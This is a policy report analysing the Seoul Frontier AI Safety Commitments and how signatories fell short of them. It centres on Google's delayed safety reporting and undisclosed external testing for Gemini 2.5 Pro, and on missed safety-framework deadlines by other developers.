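# What happens when frontier AI developers fall short of their AI summit commitments

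## What the developers promised, and to whom

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and named 16 companies that had agreed to them. Four more joined in February 2025. The signatories include most of the leading frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each signatory promised to publish its rules for handling severe risks, assess its models before release, hold back any model it could not make safe enough, and be open with the public about how it was doing these things.

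Some signatories have since fallen short, or appear to have. xAI missed a deadline, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Whether a given case counts as a breach depends on the wording of the commitments, which is looser than some press coverage suggests.

### The summits

Seoul was the second in a series of international meetings on AI. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. (Two articles of August 2025, one in Fortune by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and one in TIME, put the Seoul summit in February 2024. It met on 21 and 22 May.)

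According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session at Bletchley, world leaders and AI companies accepted that developers and governments share responsibility for safety. They also accepted that tests for dangerous capabilities should happen both before and after deployment, when a developer makes a model available for use.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the same meeting and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is part of the UK's technology department and tests frontier models, but only when developers allow it. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing had yet to give AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI had at least some access by early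 2025. In a post written just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported that AISI and its US counterpart had evaluated the company's o1-preview and o1 models under agreements with it.

### Who signed, and by when

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the first 16 signatories. On 7 February 2025, the government added more organisations to the official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

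| Home country | Agreed by 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, did not sign the Seoul commitments. It signed a domestic set instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the two texts strongly similar, since both commit developers to trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, being open about what the models can do, and setting up organisational structures for security.

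The only promise in the Seoul text with a deadline was that every signatory would publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's rules for assessing severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a danger threshold. Companies had begun publishing such documents before Seoul, in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Most frameworks concentrate on a few dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and models that act autonomously.

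In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, listed six with none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

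### The text, paragraph by paragraph

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is a short text with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The paragraphs fall under three "outcomes": companies identify, assess and manage risks (I to V), they are accountable for doing so (VI), and they are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

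Besides setting the framework deadline, the preamble says that companies' approaches "may evolve" and that a company that changes its approach must give the public an update with its reasons. A signatory can therefore rewrite or even weaken its framework without breaking this clause, as long as it explains why. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of these frameworks, includes a case where it is hard to tell whether a company met this requirement. Anthropic dropped a promise about deleting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In its public post, Anthropic announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class, but it did not mention that one.

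The preamble also lists existing good practices that signatories promise to follow, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased weights from theft. The practice that has mattered most is publicly reporting a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Companies normally do this in a model card, a document published with a model that describes it and its safety tests. Longer versions are called system cards or safety reports. OpenAI pointed to five system cards in February 2025 to show how it had kept its summit promises. It had published them since Seoul, for 4o, o1, Sora, Operator and o3-mini.

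Paragraph I commits a company to assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. The company must assess the model before deployment, but it doesn't have to let anyone else do so. It should consider results from outside evaluators and governments, again "as appropriate". A developer that tests its own model thoroughly, releases it, and only then gives it to AISI has therefore complied with paragraph I.

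Two vague terms weaken even the firm part of the commitments. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced models". That threshold rises as models improve, and each company decides for itself whether a model meets it. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model". The text also never defines deployment, so a company can dispute whether an "experimental" release to the public counts.

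Paragraphs II to IV contain the most ambitious promise. Under II, each company sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. A framework might set one at the point where a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The company explains how it chose its thresholds and gives examples, and it should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under III, the company sets out the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. Under IV, it goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below them. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

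Taken literally, this is a promise to stop, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it as one in the official announcement. But the same company picks the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and may later change the threshold. An outsider could catch a breach only if the company's framework were precise enough to check against, and most are not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a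 field. Thresholds common to all companies would have helped, and at the close of the same summit the UK government announced that 27 nations would work together on shared ones.

In paragraph V, signatories promise to keep investing in all this and to take account of emerging standards. Paragraph VI, which comes under the heading of accountability, says they will adhere to paragraphs I to V by setting up and reviewing internal governance and by assigning roles and sufficient resources. These are sensible management practices, but despite the heading, paragraph VI entitles nobody outside the company to an explanation of its conduct.

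Paragraph VII commits signatories to telling the public how they are implementing paragraphs I to VI, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information whose release would increase risk, and it may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgment itself, but it should still share whatever it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate.

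Fortune (2025) quoted this paragraph in April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was out but its model card was not. Later articles in Fortune and TIME summarized the promise as one to "publicly report" both capabilities and risk assessments, which combines two passages. The words "publicly report" come from the preamble's list, where they cover capabilities, limitations and uses. Risk assessments are covered by paragraph VII, which allows exceptions. Neither passage sets a date for publication, and the term "model card" appears nowhere in the text. A company breaks its promise if it never publishes anything about a frontier model's risks and has no good reason for withholding the information. A company that publishes three weeks after release can argue that it kept the promise, but the argument is weak if the public was using the model all that time.

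Paragraph VIII is narrower and harder to evade. Signatories agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. The words "if at all" let a company comply by reporting that no outsider took part, but not by staying silent, and paragraph VIII has no exception of its own for commercial secrets. It is less clear whether a company must name its testers, since it could describe how outsiders helped without identifying them.

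### What the text leaves out

The text sets up no body to monitor the companies, and neither host government took on that job in it. Someone who believes a company has broken a commitment has nowhere to complain, and there is no penalty, not even removal from the list of signatories. The text also has no terms for leaving, so a signatory could stop complying without notice, and nobody could say for certain whether it had quit or was in breach. The voluntary pledges that the White House collected in 2023 were a little clearer about when they would end. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies intended those pledges to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

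Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning written commitments that guide conduct but that no court or agency can enforce as such. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades several AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing" on four and "strained" on two, and finds no weaker institutional design in its sample. Its reasons include that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that rivals can undercut whoever spends most on safety. The grades cover the Seoul commitments, the White House pledges and companies' own frameworks as one group, so they assess Seoul only indirectly, but the Seoul text gives little reason to expect a better grade on enforcement.

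It is also hard to say to whom the companies made these promises, because they "undertake" to do various things but the text names no recipient. The UK and South Korea announced the commitments, but only a company's "home government", that of the country where it has its headquarters, has a defined role. For 11 of the 20 signatories that is the United States. South Korea is home to two. The UK is home to none, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and appears beside Google in the official list. The UK therefore has no stated claim to the confidential details behind the promises it helped collect, beyond whatever a company chooses to share with it as a trusted actor.

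Not everyone who welcomed the commitments in May 2024 saw these gaps as flaws. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, said in the announcement that the commitments would "ensure" that companies provided transparency and accountability. Others quoted there were more careful. Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On this view, the commitments were a first step and a standard for judging companies, and pressure on the companies would have to come from elsewhere.

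### What companies pledged in Paris and New Delhi

Neither later summit produced stronger commitments. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists among the series' original aims a venue where leading companies would present and improve their safety frameworks. France, the next host, renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and changed the emphasis. The official statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, focuses on sustainable development, open AI models and the public interest. Company pledges shifted in the same direction. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* describes two. Google joined the French government and philanthropies in backing Current AI, a $400 million public-interest initiative, and Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched ROOST, which offers free tools for detecting child sexual abuse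 material. Both may be worthwhile, but neither addresses thresholds or pre-deployment assessment.

In New Delhi, companies signed a new text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and they will strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. TIME noted that the text made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, told Nolan that delegates in the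 corridors had discussed risks, from child safety to loss of control, with greater urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The Seoul text therefore remains the main promise about severe risks that companies have made at a summit, and any claim that a company has broken such a promise has to rest on that text.

### A scale of consequences

When a company falls short, the responses range from a polite query to a fine. This report sorts them into five levels of increasing formality. A more formal response is not always more damaging, since bad press can hurt a company more than a minister's letter. The scale includes only events that happened because the company fell short of its pledge, so a law that would have passed anyway does not count. The first two levels draw attention to the company and may harm its reputation. Sanctions, meaning penalties that someone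 imposes on a company for breaking a commitment, begin at the third.

1. A question asked. Someone with standing asks about the company's conduct, and someone replies. In June 2025 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google on its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) has the minister's reply of 2 July: the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. The question went to the government, so Google itself did not have to answer anything.

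2. Public criticism. Journalists, campaigners, researchers or individual politicians accuse the company in public. The open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro that 60 UK parliamentarians signed in August 2025 belongs here, because the signatories did not speak for the government and a campaign group published it.

3. Official reproach. A government, a regulator or a summit host states in its own name that a particular company broke its commitment. A general reminder to all signatories falls short of this.

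4. Loss of a benefit. The company forfeits something it would otherwise have had, such as an invitation to the next summit, a public contract or its place on the list of signatories.

5. Legal penalty. A court or regulator imposes a fine, damages or an order. The Seoul text cannot lead to this by itself. It takes some other law, and the most direct kind is a legal backstop, a law that applies if a company breaks or abandons a voluntary pledge.

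## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a signatory apparently breaking the Seoul commitments. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, published a short model card 22 days later, and published results on dangerous capabilities 12 days after that. It did not disclose until late August that AISI had received the model after its release. Google's long silence about who outside the company had tested the model is a clearer breach of the commitments' text than the late report, which attracted most of the attention.

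### Five months of partial answers

Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini, the company's main family of general-purpose models. Google launched 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". PauseAI's briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* reports that anyone could use the model for free from the first day and that Google published nothing about safety testing at the time. PauseAI is not neutral, since it campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, but its dates agree with those in the press. By the start of April, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

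When reporters asked where the safety report was, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had run internal tests before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a report because the release was experimental. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card when the production version launches. She added that Google had already run its safety tests.

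Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that Google had not answered their questions about whether AISI or its US counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had let AISI evaluate earlier generations of Gemini.

Google published the first model card on 16 April, by which time it was calling the model a "preview". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages, much of them covering training hardware, benchmark scores and intended uses. The safety results are five automated comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model two generations older. They measure everyday matters, such as how often the model breaks Google's content rules and the tone of its refusals. On severe risks, the subject of the Seoul commitments, Google said it had run tests under its safety framework but gave no results. It said a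 report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. It did not mention any outside testers.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that he saw two possible explanations, which readers could not tell apart from the card. Either Google had released its most powerful model before it finished testing, or it had finished and was withholding the results until every user had access.

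On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. This one had results for specific dangerous capabilities and referred to unnamed "third party external testers". Google revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model.

That revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows what the public had been missing. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds well below those levels as an early warning. Google found that 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research or deceiving its overseers. But the model did reach the alert threshold for one cyber level, which is defined as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by at least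 a factor of ten. It had solved 4 of 12 security challenges designed for experienced professionals and 11 of 28 at graduate-student level. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

For more than a month, people used the model without these findings, which are the kind that safety reports exist to convey. None of them was an obvious reason to withhold the model.

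The later card also shows that the safety figures in the first card, from April, were rough. Google had re-measured the March model with improved tests, and some of the figures changed a great deal. The gain over Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions while staying safe fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.3. The improvement in handling images safely fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, while the improvement for text nearly doubled. Google reasonably warned readers not to compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards.

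A longer report followed in late June, according to Nolan. PauseAI says that none of the documents Google published between April and June named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

### The letter and Google's admission

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published the open letter from parliamentarians. Press reports counted 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, to publish a timeline for the safety reports of all future models, and to state for each release which government agencies and independent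 testers took part and exactly when.

The letter gives a less complete account than the briefing behind it. Its signatories complained that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after release, but did not mention the 17-page version or the June report. Anyone who read only the letter would have thought that Google had still published no results on dangerous capabilities. The signatories were right, however, that Google had given no real detail about external evaluations.

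TIME had the letter before publication and asked Google the unanswered question again. This time a spokesperson said that Google had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI received it only after the release on 25 March. TIME did not report when the other testers got access, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Google examined the model before its release. It is also unclear whether the US institute, which Nolan and Kahn had asked about in April, ever received it.

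### Paragraph I: assessing the risks

PauseAI argues that Google broke the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first report almost a month late and leaving external testing out of it. The argument fits paragraph I poorly, because that paragraph is about assessing risks before deployment, and a company can do that on time but publish late. A late report is at most indirect evidence of a breach, since it raises the suspicion that the tests were late too. Google denied this in both of its early statements, and wrote in the April card that it had run "a range of evaluations" before release.

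The later card leaves some doubt about the most important tests, those for severe risks. It drops the phrase "prior to release" from that sentence and moves these tests to a separate section, where Google explains that testing Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that the next generation would stay below the critical levels. That confidence rests on how the alert thresholds work. If a model stays below one, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the critical level above it. The company therefore tests at intervals, and after exceptional jumps in capability, instead of testing every model in full.

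The missing phrase may mean that Google released 2.5 Pro based partly on tests of its predecessor, and finished some of the tests on 2.5 Pro itself afterwards. But an editor may simply have cut the phrase, and the card gives no dates for the tests. Even if Google did release the model this way, it could reply that it had assessed the risks of 2.5 Pro by extrapolation, and that the extrapolation was correct, since the model reached no critical level. Paragraph I requires an assessment that takes account of the model's capabilities, but it does not explicitly require new tests on each model.

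The words "as appropriate" weaken the charge about external testing. PauseAI quotes the commitment as asking companies to consider results from "[…] external evaluations as appropriate". The full text, as AGORA reproduces it, says "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", so the cut makes outside testing look more central than it is. The sentence also mentions independent evaluators, a company's home government and other bodies that this government considers appropriate. Google's home government here is that of the United States, since the UK government listed Google and its London-based AI division as a single signatory.

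Paragraph I therefore did not oblige Google to give AISI the model before release, but Google's choice is still open to criticism. "As appropriate" implies that a company has a reason for deciding either way, and Google never explained why it released what it called its most advanced model for complex tasks without AISI's results. Giving access after release also fits poorly with the Bletchley meeting, where companies had accepted that tests should happen both before and after deployment.

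### Paragraph VII: telling the public

The delay falls under paragraph VII, the commitment to public transparency. That paragraph allows exceptions for information that would increase risk and for commercial secrets, but Google claimed neither. Its stated reason was that the model was experimental, which the text does not list as an exception. Google would also find it hard to justify an exception in retrospect, because the information it published on 28 April was presumably no more dangerous or commercially sensitive in March.

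Google may not have broken paragraph VII, because the paragraph sets no deadline. Requiring a full report on release day could also push safety staff to rush the tests or the writing, and allowing another month might produce better reports. But a company that wanted a month could have asked for it in the negotiations or announced a date at launch. Google said only that the report was "forthcoming". It seems fair to judge transparency by whether the information arrives in time to be useful, and someone deciding in early April whether to build a product on the model had no safety report to consult.

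Google's conduct falls more clearly under an older promise, the White House pledges it joined in July 2023. Nolan and Kahn describe these as committing companies to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The commitment covers public releases, so calling the model "experimental" does not exempt it. The reports were also meant to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company could responsibly disclose them, and the 16 April model card had none. But this commitment doesn't set a deadline either.

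### Paragraph VIII: explaining who tested the model

Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII. Because that paragraph includes the words "how, if at all," Google could have complied by stating that nobody outside the company had tested 2.5 Pro before release, but it did not. The first card mentioned evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", but they were Google's own staff, or at least Google did not identify them as anyone else. When asked directly about AISI, Google did not answer.

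The fuller card was only slightly better. By the 9 May version, it disclosed that external testers had examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their work mattered most for chemistry, where Google's internal tests were multiple-choice and its own experts did not assess the model's open-ended answers. Yet Google did not name the testers and wrote that it would "report solely on internal evaluations", so the public did not learn what they had found about whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

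Google could defend itself with a lenient reading of Paragraph VIII, though it has not publicly argued for one. The paragraph refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models", which might mean a general description of how the company works with outsiders, not an account for every model. It mentions governments only as an example of an external actor, after the words "such as", and again sets no date. But on this reading, a single sentence in a safety framework would satisfy the paragraph for years, even if no outsider had ever seen a particular model, and it is hard to see what purpose the paragraph would then serve.

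PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, which is fair for the period up to late August 2025, when Google disclosed AISI's role, 157 days after release. After that, it is fairer to say that Google explained itself very late, and to a magazine instead of in one of its own reports. Google still hadn't given the testers' dates, which the letter requested but paragraph VIII doesn't require.

### Whether an "experimental" model is deployed

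Doshi's distinction between an experiment and a production launch has some merit. Developers often test a new product with a limited group and fix its faults before a general release, and it would be odd to demand a finished safety report for every prototype. But Google did not restrict Gemini 2.5 Pro to a limited group. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had posted on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Kahn and Nolan describe somewhat narrower access to the preview in mid-April, through two of Google's testing services and with limits on use, but Google was also making it widely available to American college students at the time.

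The parliamentarians argued that once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that invites the public to report when the brakes fail.

Google's own documents show that the model that got a card on 16 April was the one the public had been using since 25 March without a card, under a different label. Google explained in a footnote to the 9 May card that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now go by the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The benchmark results for the preview in the April card also came from the version with the March experimental name. If the April version was ready for a safety report, so was the March one, unless the tests were incomplete.

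A narrow definition of deployment would also weaken the rest of the commitments, because deployment is the only firm deadline for an assessment in paragraph I. If experimental releases don't count as deployment, a company could release an unassessed model worldwide as long as it called the model experimental. Doshi, however, was explaining why a model card was missing, and she insisted that the tests were complete. Neither she nor the spokespeople who answered TIME and the other reporters argued that the model fell outside the Seoul text.

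Public access is also an imperfect test. A developer can use a powerful model internally, or give it to selected customers, long before the public can use it, and some of the worst risks could arise at that stage. The parliamentarians' definition would have settled the case of 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't cover those earlier uses.

### Google's defence

Google's replies were much less specific than the accusations. In April a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August the company told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting processes and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It did not address the commitments paragraph by paragraph or say how it interpreted them.

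The August statement was also misleadingly worded. Google wrote that "as part of our development process", its models undergo rigorous checks by testers including AISI, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that AISI had tested the model before release. The wording is barely consistent with what Google told TIME, since Google kept developing 2.5 Pro after March. But without TIME's report of when AISI got the model, the statement would have misled the public.

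Some people have offered a better defence of Google, that other companies did worse, but this has no bearing on whether Google kept its promises, because each signatory made them for itself. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had earlier taken 22 days to publish a report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's reports of late April and June were at least substantial. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is in London, so the letter doesn't show which developer behaved worst.

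### What Google did with later models

Google reported faster on the models that followed, although the record is patchy and the dates are not always easy to compare.

| Model | Release | Safety documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | 25 March 2025, to the public | Short card on 16 April, dangerous-capability results on 28 April | 22 and 34 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 6 May 2025, to the public | Revised card on 9 May | 3 days |
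| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, to the public | Model card on the same day | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Still unreleased on 3 September 2026 | None due | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected users | Post about safety on 13 October, report dated October | 13 days to the post |

The three-day gap in May 2025 makes Google's reporting look slightly better than it was. For most severe risks, Google relied on its test results for the March version instead of testing the May version, and it repeated only some of the cyber tests.

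Gemini 3 Pro is the most useful comparison, because it was a flagship model that Google released to the public less than three months after the letter. Google published the model card on the day of release. It also wrote in its launch announcement that it had given AISI early access and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google had named the same three testers to TIME, but this time it volunteered the information, and AISI did not have to wait for the release.

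Gemini 3.5 offers no such comparison. Google had expected to release the Pro model by mid-July 2026 but missed that date. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) relayed that the model's coding was part of the problem. On 21 July, Google had launched three smaller models, but the Pro version was still missing (iClarified, *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber*, 2026). It still had not appeared by early September, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google also publishes cards for its smaller Flash models, such as the *Gemini 3.8 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind), but a company can argue that such models are not at the frontier and so fall outside the commitments.

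Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement on 30 September. According to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026), Google first gave access to selected cyber defenders and partners, and planned to widen access only after further safety and performance testing. Google explained its approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

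Google's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first model card for 2.5 Pro was seven. It has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on Google's work with other third parties. The report is far closer to what paragraph VIII calls for than anything Google published in April 2025.

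Whether the Argon report was late depends on when the model counts as deployed. Google published the report about two weeks after 30 September, which is not much better than the 22 days it took in 2025. But the parliamentarians had asked Google to treat a model as deployed when it is publicly accessible, and by that definition Argon had not been deployed on 30 September. Its limited release to people who defend computer systems is also much closer to what Doshi described in 2025 than the release she was defending.

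### Why better practice does not prove that the letter worked

The letter of August 2025 may have contributed to the same-day card of November, which came after it, and early access for AISI addressed one of the letter's main complaints. But Google had started to change course before the letter. It had promised a report on dangerous capabilities in the first model card and published results 12 days later, and it took only three days to update the card in May. Bankston and other critics had been complaining in the press since April, so even if outside pressure moved Google, the letter was only part of that pressure.

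New legal duties in the European Union, a large market, are a more obvious reason for Google to produce a 90-page report than a letter from British politicians. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, four weeks before the letter. The accompanying code of practice calls for a "Safety and Security Model Report", and Google gave its Argon document nearly the same name. Competition may have been another reason, since OpenAI was by then publishing safety reports for GPT-5 and other recent models on the day of release.

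The models had also become more capable, which is itself a reason for caution. When Google introduced Deep Think, an experimental reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, it took extra time for safety evaluations and gave trusted testers access before any wide release. SecurityBrief US quotes the company's explanation that it was "defining the frontier". Argon went first to cyber defenders, and 2.5 Pro had already triggered Google's internal alert for cyberattack risk. A developer that follows its own framework would be more careful with later models even if nobody had complained.

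Better evidence of the letter's influence would be a change that matched its specific requests, such as a public definition of deployment or a fixed timetable for reports, or an account from inside Google of how the company reacted. Comparing Google with developers that received no letter would also help. If they sped up their reporting as much over the same months, the letter probably made little difference. The only disclosure that can be tied closely to the letter is Google's answer about AISI, which the company declined to give in April but gave when TIME was about to publish the accusation. Even then, the reporter's question may have mattered as much as the letter.

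## Missed deadlines, missing reports and rewritten frameworks

Google had a safety framework and published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though late. Other signatories never published a framework, released models with no safety report, or withdrew promises. None of them faced anything worse than public criticism. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The wording of the Seoul text may allow this change.

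### Signatories that missed the Paris deadline

The six signatories that still had no safety framework in December 2025 had all missed the Paris deadline in February. The deadline did prompt other companies to act. METR (2025) listed 12 frameworks in March, including one from Amazon whose file name suggests that staff finished it the day before the summit. In December METR still counted the same 12.

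01.ai and MiniMax joined the commitments only three days before the deadline, which reasonably excuses them for missing it in February but not for still having no published framework in December. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index's reviewers criticised the company for deferring entirely to government guidance. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. It did not assess the other four companies, so METR's December list is the latest evidence on them.

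In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the index penalises open developers, because the businesses that download its models decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. These arguments are about who should control the safeguards, and they don't explain why Mistral hasn't published the document it promised when Meta, which also let people download its Llama models, published one.

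A signatory could argue instead that the commitments cover only frontier models and that it no longer builds any. The text partly supports this, since a framework is meant to show how a company develops its "frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. But the company would be admitting that it had fallen behind, and the governments would still list it as a signatory.

Some of the companies that published a framework also fell short. Under paragraph IV, a company should set out when it would not develop or deploy a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, said nine days after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to meet every part of the commitment. It named Meta,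 xAI and Mistral.

### xAI's draft and the silence that followed

xAI (2025) did produce a document for the Paris deadline, dated 10 February, but marked every page "DRAFT". The company expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development", so it covered no version of Grok, xAI's family of models, that people were using or engineers were building. It also left the thresholds for a later version and printed them as "X%", with examples.

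Some of the examples were strict. On a test of practical virology, xAI's example limit was a score of 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. To stay under 15%, xAI would have had to make Grok refuse many of the questions or be much less knowledgeable than its rivals. But the examples were not binding, and xAI also allowed itself to release a model that exceeded a threshold if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

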